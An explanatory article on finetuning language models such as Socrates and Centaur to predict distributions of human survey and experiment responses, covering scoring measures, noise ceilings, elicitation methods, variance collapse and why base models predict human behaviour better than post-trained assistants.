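# Finetuning language models to predict distributions of human responses in behavioural experiments

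## What does it mean to predict a distribution of responses?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Since about 2022, social scientists have used them to simulate participants in surveys and experiments. Some research groups have since trained these models on the recorded answers of real participants. They want a model that can take a description of a new experiment and predict what share of a group would choose each option, and how those shares would change if the experimenters changed what people read beforehand. The best-known results are Socrates, Centaur and Chiron. They are behavioural foundation models, meaning language models trained further on a large collection of human behavioural data for use across many tasks.

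Researchers in this field use "alignment" to mean how closely a model's responses resemble human behaviour, including people's mistakes. This sense is unrelated to safety or obedience, and Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish the two in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

### One experiment, two distributions

In an invented experiment, researchers randomly split 200 people into two groups of 100. One group reads a headline about how few young Americans have any savings, and the other reads a headline about the weather. Everyone then answers a survey question that *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses as an illustration: how much does the stability of the American economy worry you? Answers run from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal).

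The two hundred people are the participants. Each version of the experiment, here each headline, is a condition. The question by which the experimenters measure the effect of the headline is the outcome. Suppose the answers come out like this:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy headline | 4% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 25% | 22% | 15% | 4.8 |
| Weather headline | 8% | 10% | 15% | 22% | 20% | 16% | 9% | 4.2 |

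The treatment effect is the change in the outcome that the condition causes, estimated here as 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6 points. Random assignment justifies the causal interpretation because, apart from chance, the two groups differ only in what they read. To compare effects across questions with different scales, researchers usually divide the difference by the standard deviation within the conditions, which measures how far answers typically lie from their group's mean. Here the standard deviation is about 1.65, so the standardised effect size, Cohen's d, is about 0.36.

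The result of the experiment is the pair of rows in the table. Each row is a response distribution, the share of a group that gives each possible answer. Four people read the gloomy headline and were not worried at all. They were not wrong, because the question has no right answer. A model that returned "5" for the first group and "4" for the second would have missed most of the result.

Predicting only the mean response would not be enough either. If half of a message's readers answered 1 and half answered 7, the mean would be 4, the same as if everyone had answered 4. More generally, Kolluri and colleagues point out that studies use different statistical tests (t-tests, analysis of variance, regressions), but all of these tests depend on the distribution of responses under each condition. A model that predicts those distributions correctly therefore also predicts the test results.

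### From next tokens to answer options

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the tokens so far are t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, the model computes p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁), where the vertical bar means "given". In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but the reverse is true after "Can you eat". To write text, the software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

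To predict the distribution of answers to a survey question, the researcher gives the model the headline, the question and the scale, ends the prompt where the answer belongs, and reads off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "7". These add up to slightly less than one because the model also gives some probability to other continuations, so the researcher divides each by their sum. If the seven probabilities sum to 0.92 and "5" has 0.23, the predicted share of fives is 0.23 / 0.92 = 25%. If an answer has several spellings, the researcher adds their probabilities. For example, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and treated different spellings of a candidate's name as one answer.

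Researchers can elicit a distribution from a model by reading its token probabilities, having it answer the question many times and counting the answers, or asking it for percentages. The choice matters because the methods can give different results. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe a group's distribution better than they simulate it.

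The probabilities depend on the model's training, which happens in stages. A base model has completed only the first stage, in which it learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text.

Post-training turns a base model into a usable product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Binz and colleagues distinguish training to follow users' requests, training to reach correct answers through written reasoning, and training to handle images. The second kind may be poorly suited to predicting people's responses in the example experiment, which has no correct answer.

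Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, here a dataset of human responses. The model is given the description of an experiment, and training adjusts its weights to make the answer a participant actually gave more probable. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), the forerunner of Centaur, was an early demonstration with Meta's LLaMA. Unmodified, LLaMA predicted people's choices between gambles about as well as random guessing. After Binz and Schulz fitted a new final layer to human choices, it narrowly beat a model that psychologists had designed for the task.

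### The group and the person

Let y stand for an answer, c for a condition and x for a person's traits, such as age, sex and politics. Then:

- p(y | c) is the distribution of a whole group's answers under condition c. In the table, p(5 | gloomy) = 0.25.
- p(y | x, c) is the distribution of answers for a person with traits x under condition c.

Each person gives one answer, but a list of traits describes a kind of person, and people of the same kind give different answers. A model can therefore predict a distribution of responses for that description. Kolluri and colleagues imagine ten 42-year-old men who respond to the same material on a scale from 0 to 2. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A perfect model would assign these answers probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%.

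If that perfect model is scored on each participant's answer, and its guesses are random draws from the correct probabilities, it misses by 0.92 points on average. A model that always answers "1" misses by only 0.80, so it scores better even though its distribution is completely wrong. In the 40 studies on which Kolluri and colleagues tested their models, always guessing the mean of the scale also beat random draws from the true human answers in 30% of cases. Predicting what a particular participant answered, called individual-level prediction, is therefore a different task from predicting a distribution, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

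The two distributions are nevertheless tied together. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(y | c) = Σₓ p(x | c) · p(y | x, c),

where p(x | c) is the share of people in condition c who have traits x. For an actual sample of N people with traits x₁, …, x_N, this becomes a plain average:

p(y | c) = (1/N) · [p(y | x₁, c) + … + p(y | x_N, c)].

Suppose 60 of the hundred readers of the gloomy headline are under fifty and 40 are older, and that the younger readers have a 45% chance of answering 6 or 7 and the older readers a 25% chance. The expected share for the group is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 25% = 37%, which agrees with the table. Shares in real samples vary around the expected share, and they vary more when the sample is small. Random assignment gives the two conditions the same mix of people, up to chance, so a shift in p(y | c) between them is due to the headline rather than to differences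 between the readers.

The group distribution p(y | c) does not determine p(y | x, c), so a model's agreement with the first is not evidence about the second. A model that assigned 37% to both younger and older readers could predict the group perfectly while being wrong about each age group.

### What researchers want the predictions for

Experiments on people are "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate", as the researcher Jacy Anthis told Stanford University (2025). A decent forecast of the response distributions would help researchers plan a study before running it. Someone with thirty candidate messages could drop the least promising and test the rest on people. Someone drafting a questionnaire could try out several wordings inexpensively; Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for one of their simulated surveys. Researchers could also use a forecast of the effect size to decide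 how many participants to recruit.

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 460 social scientists about the probable uses and risks of simulations. They also tested how well simulations worked for piloting, choosing between interventions and identifying findings that need replication.

### Prompted profiles and variance collapse

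The first attempts involved no finetuning. GPT-3 had learned from the writing of internet users, who are not a fair sample of the American electorate, so Argyle and colleagues used the averaging equation above to correct for this. They took the traits of real participants in the American National Election Studies, wrote each participant's traits as a short first-person backstory, had GPT-3 continue from it, and averaged the results over the backstories. They called this "silicon sampling". GPT-3's estimate of Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the human respondents, and its estimate of Donald Trump's share in 2020 was 47.2%, against 41.2%. The method worked best where party loyalty already largely determined the vote. Across the individual backstories, GPT-3's votes correlated strongly with the human ones, except among pure independents, where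 the correlation in 2020 was 0.02.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reran classic studies with simulated participants who differed only in surname and title, and larger models mostly reproduced the human findings more faithfully. In the largest test, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments and compared the simulated answers across conditions. The predicted treatment effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large.

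*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Bisbee and colleagues (2024) with showing that models produce narrower distributions of answers than people do, a fault it calls variance collapse. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents make some responses look nearly universal. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that in a simulated shopping experiment, several models recovered which combinations of brand and promotion people preferred. But when predicting whether people would buy at all, most models either gave the same answer every time or got the pattern across conditions backwards.

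A group's answers vary both between kinds of people and among people of the same kind. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured both parts by building a simulated counterpart for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and comparing answers to 15 attitude questions. As a fraction of total human variance, the traits in the profile accounted for 0.192 among the humans, 0.617 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. The variation between runs of the same profile was only 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained. In the notation above, the models' p(y | x, c) changes too much from one x to the next and is too narrow at each x.

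A model that predicts too little spread can lead an experimenter to recruit too few participants. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., 2026) points out that a standardised effect is the difference in means divided by the within-condition spread, so too little spread makes the effect look too large. In the example of the two headlines, if a model predicted both means perfectly but only half the standard deviation, Cohen's d would rise from 0.36 to 0.73. A common rule of thumb recommends about 16/d² participants per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which gives roughly 120 for the true d and 30 for the model's. A researcher who trusted the model and recruited 30 per condition would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the real effect.

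Finetuning on human responses is supposed to fix variance collapse. The recorded answers contain the spread, so a model that learns to give them their proper probabilities should reproduce it. Kolluri and colleagues report encouraging results. With all scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation in their test studies was 0.192 for human answers, 0.154 for answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 0.195 for answers from a finetuned Socrates model.

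Training on human data doesn't guarantee that predictions will vary as much as human answers do. Ku and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, on answers from the same Taiwanese election survey that they used to test language models. Its predictions had 0.72 times the human standard deviation, a narrower spread than that of two of the three language models tested without finetuning. A predictor that returns only its best guess for each person will tend to vary too little, whatever data it was trained on. The spread was also too narrow in a second version of Socrates, which Kolluri and colleagues trained to prefer a person's actual answer over somebody else's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that the median spread of this version's answers was 0.49 times the human one on outcomes held out of its training.

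## How is the match between predicted and human distributions scored?

Suppose 100 people rate a statement from 1 to 5, and the numbers choosing each rating, from lowest to highest, are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 25. Model A predicts that everyone will answer 4. Model B predicts shares of 10%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 20%. Which model scores better, and by how much, depends on the measure. B looks like the better forecast, but A scores better on one common measure.

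### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Write P for the human distribution, in which a share pₖ of people give answer k, and Q for the model's distribution, with shares qₖ. Total variation distance (TVD) adds up the gaps between the shares and halves the sum:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ · (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_K − q_K|),

where K is the number of possible answers. The halving avoids double counting, because anyone missing from one answer turns up at another. The result is the share of simulated people who would have to change their answer to reproduce the human distribution. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions have no answer in common. B scores 0.10 and A scores 0.60, since 60 of A's hundred 4s belong elsewhere. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, define distributional alignment as this distance, averaged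 over questions and groups.

Total variation ignores how far the simulated people would have to move. A model that turned ten of the human 4s into 5s would score 0.10, and so would a model that turned them into 1s, which is a much worse mistake on a rating scale. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, counts the steps. Let Fₖ be the share of people who answer k or lower, and Gₖ the model's prediction of that share. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 with equal steps,

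W(P, Q) = (|F₁ − G₁| + … + |F_{K−1} − G_{K−1}|) / (K − 1).

The human cumulative shares are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.75, and prediction B's are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.80. The absolute gaps between them sum to 0.30, and dividing by 4, the number of steps from 1 to 5, gives a distance of 0.075. Prediction A's cumulative shares are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the same calculation gives 0.20. Changing ten of 100 responses from 4 to 5 shifts the distribution by 0.025, and changing them from 4 to 1 shifts it by 0.075.

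Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, chose Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. In their example, most people answer "somewhat likely". A model that favours "very likely" is closer to the human responses than one that favours "very unlikely", but both are equally wrong under a score that checks only the top answer.

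Wasserstein distance treats all steps on the scale as the same size, and it makes no sense for unordered options such as political parties. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) therefore uses total variation for votes and Wasserstein distance for agreement scales.

Wasserstein distance can also make variance collapse look milder than total variation distance does. A uniform guess, which gives each of the five answers 20%, has a total variation distance of 0.25 from the human answers and a Wasserstein distance of 0.175. A is more than twice as far from the human answers as this guess by total variation, but only slightly further by Wasserstein distance.

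### Kullback–Leibler divergence and negative log-likelihood

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares as ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K).

Swapping P and Q changes the result. The forward direction, with the human distribution first, weights each answer by the number of people who gave it, so it heavily penalises a model for assigning a low probability to a common answer. With natural logarithms, B scores 0.034. A's score is infinite because A assigned zero probability to answers that 60 people gave.

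The reverse direction, KL(Q‖P), weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so answers the model never gives add nothing to the sum. B scores 0.039 and A scores 0.92, which is poor but finite. A model that could give only one answer would minimise the reverse divergence by picking the most popular one, as A does. Researchers call the forward direction "mass-covering" and the reverse direction "mode-seeking". Suh and colleagues train on the forward divergence because it pushes a model to cover all the answers people give. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIMBENCH* that base models learn by minimising a forward divergence, while a common form of post-training minimises a reverse one.

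Negative log-likelihood needs only the recorded answers y₁, …, y_N of N people:

NLL = −(1/N) · [log q(y₁) + … + log q(y_N)].

For the hundred people in the example, B has a negative log-likelihood of 1.449, compared with 1.609 for the uniform guess and 1.415 for a model that exactly predicted the human shares. The difference of 0.034 between B and the exact model is B's forward KL divergence. In general, negative log-likelihood equals the forward KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on how varied the human answers are, so a high value can mean a bad model or a question that divides people. Because the measure works on single answers, it suits training, and Kolluri and colleagues minimised it to produce their main Socrates models.

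Neither logarithmic measure reflects the order of the answers, and a single zero probability in the wrong place makes either infinite. Hu and colleagues preferred total variation partly because it is always finite. As a check, they scored a subset of their models with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL divergence, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92.

### Why individual accuracy picks a different winner

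Kolluri and colleagues also score individual-level predictions. They take the average gap between the model's guess and the participant's answer, divide it by the length of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. A's guesses are off by an average of 0.8 points on a scale 4 points long, so its accuracy is 80%. If B draws one random answer per participant from its predicted shares, its accuracy is 67.5%.

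| Prediction | Total variation | Wasserstein | Forward KL | Negative log-likelihood | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 4 | 0.60 | 0.200 | infinite | infinite | 80% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 1.449 | 67.5% |
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 1.609 | 61.5% |
| Exact human shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.415 | 70.5% |

Even the exact human distribution reaches only 70.5%, so B's errors are not the main reason it loses. As with the ten 42-year-old men described earlier, a single fixed guess scores better than random draws from the correct probabilities. Here the best guess is the median answer, 4, because it is closest to the human answers on average. Raising this accuracy therefore conflicts with matching the distribution.

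The conflict arises from scoring a single guess. Negative log-likelihood also uses individual answers, but the true probabilities minimise it, and it ranks B far above A. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, has the same property. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used it to score simulations of 200 survey participants. Most comparisons still score single guesses. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy or mean absolute error for individuals and Wasserstein distance for groups, and found that good results for individuals do not always come with good results for groups, or the reverse.

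### The uniform guess and the SimBench score

A distance means little until one knows what an ignorant model and a perfect model would score. For the lower reference point, most researchers use the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues built it into the score of their benchmark SimBench, which combines 20 datasets of human responses:

S(P, Q) = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where U is the uniform distribution. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the example TVD(P, U) is 0.25, so B scores 100 · (1 − 0.10/0.25) = 60, and A scores 100 · (1 − 0.60/0.25) = −140. The best of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested scored 40.8.

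This formula is undefined when people split evenly over the options, because its denominator is then zero. When they split almost evenly, a small error produces a huge negative score. SimBench therefore divides by the average of TVD(P, U) over all questions in a dataset. If that average were 0.35, B would score 71 and A would score −71. A model's published score on one question thus depends partly on which other questions are in the dataset.

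Hu and colleagues chose the uniform guess because it contains no knowledge of how people answer, which also makes it easy to beat. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 simulate 1,052 Americans from their demographic traits and compared the simulated answers with the real ones on 150 survey questions. The simulation matched 60.4% of answers, compared with 35% for random guessing and 59.3% for always giving the sample's most common answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends adding several simple statistical predictors to every benchmark, because a ranking of language models alone can't show that all of them do worse than a method that doesn't use one.

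### The noise ceiling

The upper reference point, called the noise ceiling, is harder to set. It is the expected score of a model that predicts the population's true distribution exactly. Even this model would not exactly match the recorded distribution, because the recorded answers come from a limited number of people, and another sample from the same population would have answered somewhat differently.

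Kolluri and colleagues estimate this sampling noise by bootstrapping. They resample the recorded answers with replacement and measure the Wasserstein distance between the new sample and the original, then average the distances over 100 repetitions. In the five-point example, the same procedure with total variation would give about 0.07 for 100 participants and about 0.02 for 1,000. B's distance of 0.10 is therefore a clear error with 1,000 participants, but not far above the noise with 100.

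Ceilings differ greatly between datasets. On one set of opinion questions, Suh and colleagues report a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 for a uniform guess and 0.031 for resampled humans. In the studies that Kolluri and colleagues held out of training, the figures are 0.203 and 0.125. A model with a distance of 0.10 would be mediocre on the first dataset and better than the supposed limit on the second. Many researchers don't account for the ceiling. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviewed examples of how researchers validate simulations and found that few of them considered noise or bias in the human data.

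Ceilings for other scores are estimated differently. For correlations, researchers can split the participants in half and measure how well one half predicts the other. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) did this with average ratings from many societies and obtained a ceiling of 0.90 after correcting for the smaller size of the halves. For individual-level accuracy, the natural ceiling is how consistently people answer the same questions. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers matched the original ones.

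A model can appear to beat a bootstrap ceiling. When Kolluri and colleagues tested a model on held-out conditions of studies it had otherwise trained on, its distance was 0.063 and the bootstrap figure was 0.090. They suggest that the predictions were about as close to the data as another sample of people would be. But the bootstrap figure is an average, not a floor. The smallest possible distance from the recorded answers is zero, and a model can get below the average in several ways:

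- It can know who was in the sample. Bootstrap resampling redraws the participants, so the mix of young and old varies from one draw to the next. A model that receives the traits of the actual participants always has the right mix.
- It can have learned from the same people. In some of the studies each participant answered under several conditions, so training on three quarters of the conditions can teach a model the quirks of the very people whose remaining answers are the test.
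- It can be free of sampling noise. Two real samples of equal size differ by about 1.4 times the bootstrap distance, because both are noisy. If a researcher reads a model's probabilities directly, only the human side is noisy, so the model can come closer to the data than a second group of people would.

The figure of 0.090 also looks too high. The dataset has 2.9 million responses to 5,998 combinations of condition and question, or about 480 per combination. With that many responses, the average bootstrap distance can't exceed about 0.02, whatever the question. An average of 0.090 implies about 20 responses or fewer. Either combinations with very few responses dominate the average, or Kolluri and colleagues resampled fewer answers than they used to score the model, which would make the ceiling too easy to beat. A score below 0.090 is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached the limit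 of what anyone could predict.

Noise ceilings can also be wrong for statistical reasons. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) tested several estimators on artificial data, for which the true ceiling is known. Two of them overestimated low ceilings when there were few repetitions, and the bias disappeared as repetitions increased. The paper is about brain recordings, but behavioural experiments with few participants per condition carry a similar risk.

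### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

All these scores take the model's distribution as given, but that distribution can be quite different depending on how it is elicited. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. In its example, the model assigns probabilities of 21%, 65%, 10% and 4% to the four option letters, but states 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% when asked for percentages. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.30, which is larger than the distance between the uniform guess and the human distribution in the five-point example.

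Reading token probabilities takes one query and adds no sampling noise. But it requires access to the probabilities, and many providers return them for only the 20 or so most probable tokens. It also takes more work when answers are longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimated that reading the probabilities for a choice among 300 airports would take 300 to 900 passes through the model per distribution.

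Repeated sampling works with any model, but it adds noise, and the results depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Kolluri and colleagues sampled their open models at a temperature of 0.6. At that setting, a model with exactly the right probabilities for the five-point item would answer 4 about 53% of the time instead of 40%. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) identifies temperature as one cause of reduced variance in simulated answers.

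Asking the model for percentages avoids both problems, but it then describes a group instead of simulating its members. Its description may not match the answers it gives as a participant.

Meister and colleagues distinguished between having information about a distribution and being able to reproduce it. They told models that a coin lands heads with a given probability and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from those in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

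The same thing happened with survey and book-preference questions. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.550 by token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. A uniform guess scored 0.363. GPT-4 was the worst model in the comparison by one method and nearly the best by another. Part of the difference between the sequence and the stated percentages is sampling noise, since 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115. Sampling noise can't explain the token-probability result, because that method involves no sampling.

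These models date from 2023 and 2024, but later comparisons gave similar results. Hu and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated percentages for several instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests. All of them scored better with stated percentages, and many scored far below zero with token probabilities. Base models did reasonably well with token probabilities. SimBench therefore reads token probabilities from base models and asks the others for percentages. This is a sensible way to show each kind of model at its best, but a gap on SimBench between a base model and its post-trained version reflects both the training and the method of getting predictions.

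Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with eight methods, ten open-weight models, four political surveys and 32 million simulated responses. They obtained an answer or a distribution for each simulated person and averaged within groups such as women or residents of one state. Asking the model to state percentages reduced total variation distance by about 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one, compared with the popular method of reading the first token's probabilities. For the 2016 American election, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Letting models reason in writing before they answered did not consistently help. For individual-level predictions, making the model pick a single option worked best in three of the four surveys, so the conflict between predicting individuals and predicting distributions also affects the choice of method.

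Stated percentages do not always score better than repeated sampling. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested 15 models on three surveys, using a score of 100% minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance. Without demographic details in the prompt, the strongest models of five families averaged 80.1% with stated percentages and 64.0% with repeated sampling. One of the five, a small OLMo model, did better with sampling on two of the surveys. The comparison also puts sampling at a disadvantage because it used only five answers per question. On the five-point item, five draws from the exact human distribution would lose about 14 points by chance. After a simple regression fitted to human data corrected the models' distributions, the averages were 85.1% for stated percentages and 84.6% for sampling. Much of the gap between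 the methods is therefore systematic error that a modest amount of human data can remove.

A researcher can also try many defensible set-ups and report the one that looks best. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) computed the Wasserstein distance to human data separately for each of many configurations. Ahnert and colleagues cite this work as showing that simulated responses vary widely with the prompt and the model. A published distance is more convincing if the researchers fixed the model, prompt, temperature and elicitation method before seeing the human answers.

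### From a narrow spread to an inflated effect

Experimenters usually care more about the difference between conditions than about the distribution in each one. When they report that difference as Cohen's d, variance collapse inflates it. A difference of 0.5 points gives a d of 0.4 if the standard deviation within conditions is 1.25, but 1.0 if it is 0.5. When the predicted means are right, the inflation factor is the human standard deviation divided by the model's. If the ratio of human to GPT-4o spread within conditions were the same as the ratio of the overall spreads that Kolluri and colleagues measured, the d calculated from GPT-4o's predictions would be a quarter too large even with perfect means.

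Low variation in a model's answers distorts significance tests more than it distorts d. The F statistic in an analysis of variance divides the variance between conditions by the variance within them, so halving the standard deviation doubles d but quadruples F. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) ran each prompt 190 times and treated every run as a participant. Its F values were far above those in the original human study, which it attributes to low variability within groups, and it switched to tests based on ranks. If a model gives the same answer every time, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

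Models probably often predict differences in means that are too large, as well as spreads that are too narrow. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulations overestimated effect sizes by a factor of 2 to 10, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites findings of significant effects where the original studies found none. Narrow spread alone would explain a tenfold overestimate only if the model's standard deviation were a tenth of the human one. Park and colleagues measured compressed variance and inflated effects separately. Adding each person's interview and survey answers to the prompt closed 57% of the gap between simulated and human variance and 46% of the gap in effect sizes, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 27% to 73%). Researchers can separate narrow spread from exaggerated differences in means by reporting the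 raw difference in means next to d.

A good distance score doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the treatment effect either, because researchers usually calculate the distance separately for each condition. In the experiment with the gloomy headline and the weather headline, the human means were 4.8 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Suppose a model predicted the average of the two human distributions for both groups. Its Wasserstein distance would be 0.05 in each condition, about half that of a uniform guess, but its predicted treatment effect would be zero. To find out whether a model predicts effects, researchers have to compare the predicted difference between conditions with the observed difference.

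## Why do assistants resemble people less than the base models they come from?

Most researchers who simulate participants with a language model use an assistant, because assistants follow instructions and are easy to obtain. To test whether this choice makes the simulation worse, Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on the recorded behaviour of 208,021 people. The base models predicted the behaviour better in almost every pairing. Hu and colleagues, however, found that most large assistants beat their base models on SimBench. The two results are compatible, mainly because the two teams gave the models different tasks and read their predictions in different ways.

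### Predicting a participant's next response

Binz and colleagues assembled their dataset, Psych-201, through a public call to other researchers. It contains 25.9 million responses from hundreds of experiments on topics such as risky choice, memory, moral judgement and learning from rewards. It is 3.5 times the size of its predecessor, Psych-101, the training data for Centaur.

Each record is a transcript of one person's complete session. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string such as "bloodshed" or "bunkpunk" is an English word and another if it isn't. The transcript contains the instructions, every string and every key press. The participant in the published example classed "seaplane" as a non-word, and a model that predicts people well has to give some probability to such mistakes.

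Binz and colleagues fed each transcript to a model and recorded the probability it assigned to each response, given everything before it, including the same person's earlier responses. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood over held-out participants. For each experiment, they measured the gap between a base model and its post-trained version with Cohen's d, which here compares the scores of two models instead of the answers in two conditions. On average, the base models predicted responses better than all three kinds of post-trained model, with a d of 0.11 for instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to handle images.

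By the usual rule of thumb, even a d of 0.2 is small. The finding is persuasive because it holds across three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), small and large versions, and all three kinds of post-training. The best model overall was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.557, equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 21%.

The transcripts are plain text, but developers train assistants on text laid out as a chat, which might have put the assistants at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each assistant's own chat formatting. The assistants did even worse, especially those in the Qwen3 family.

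Across generations of Qwen models, the average d for instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants have therefore fallen further behind their own base models, but they don't necessarily predict people worse than older assistants did, because the base models improved over the same period. The trend comes from a single developer, so it may not hold for others.

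Post-training made predictions worse in every domain, especially in reasoning tasks and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in psycholinguistics because they are models of human language. In reasoning tasks, people rely on rules of thumb that often produce errors, and training for correct answers may overwrite what a base model had learned about those errors. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly.

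### Games with and without a history

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much larger advantage for base models, and also some settings where it reverses. ("Alignment" in their title means post-training towards answers that human raters approve of.) They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of repeated game:

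- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value every round.
- In persuasion, a seller who can see a product's quality sends messages to a buyer over 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers.
- In the matrix games, two players choose between two options at the same time, ten times in a row. One of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

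For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the history so far and read the token probabilities of the possible choices. They then correlated the predicted probability of, say, accepting an offer with what people did. In each pair of models, the one with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, and pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3.

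| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, the base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22. They still won about five to one when both models received identical prompts, whether as plain text or as a chat, so formatting doesn't explain the difference. Describing the player as selfish, emotional or inexperienced didn't help either.

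The last two rows come from other datasets, in which people played each game once or chose between two gambles. The post-trained models predicted these choices better than the base models did. Within the repeated games, they also predicted better in the first round of bargaining, winning 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. Post-training favours responses that raters approve of, such as cooperative and fair ones. In a simple one-off game, people behave roughly as theory recommends, and their choices correlate at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions also correlate more strongly with that equilibrium than the base models' do (0.41 compared with 0.28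 on average). Over repeated rounds, people start to bluff, retaliate and build reputations, and a model that leans towards approved behaviour fails to predict this.

The result is less certain than the win counts suggest, because many of the pairs are closely related models. Qwen models alone account for 97 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. Still, base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families. The data may also not fully represent how people treat each other, because the participants were playing against language models, in most of the games without being told.

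Another possible explanation is that post-trained models make poorer use of the history. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, gave models a series of examples from one source, often one person's earlier answers, and had them predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tasks with right answers, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So instruction-tuned models could still learn from examples in general, but adapted less well to a particular source.

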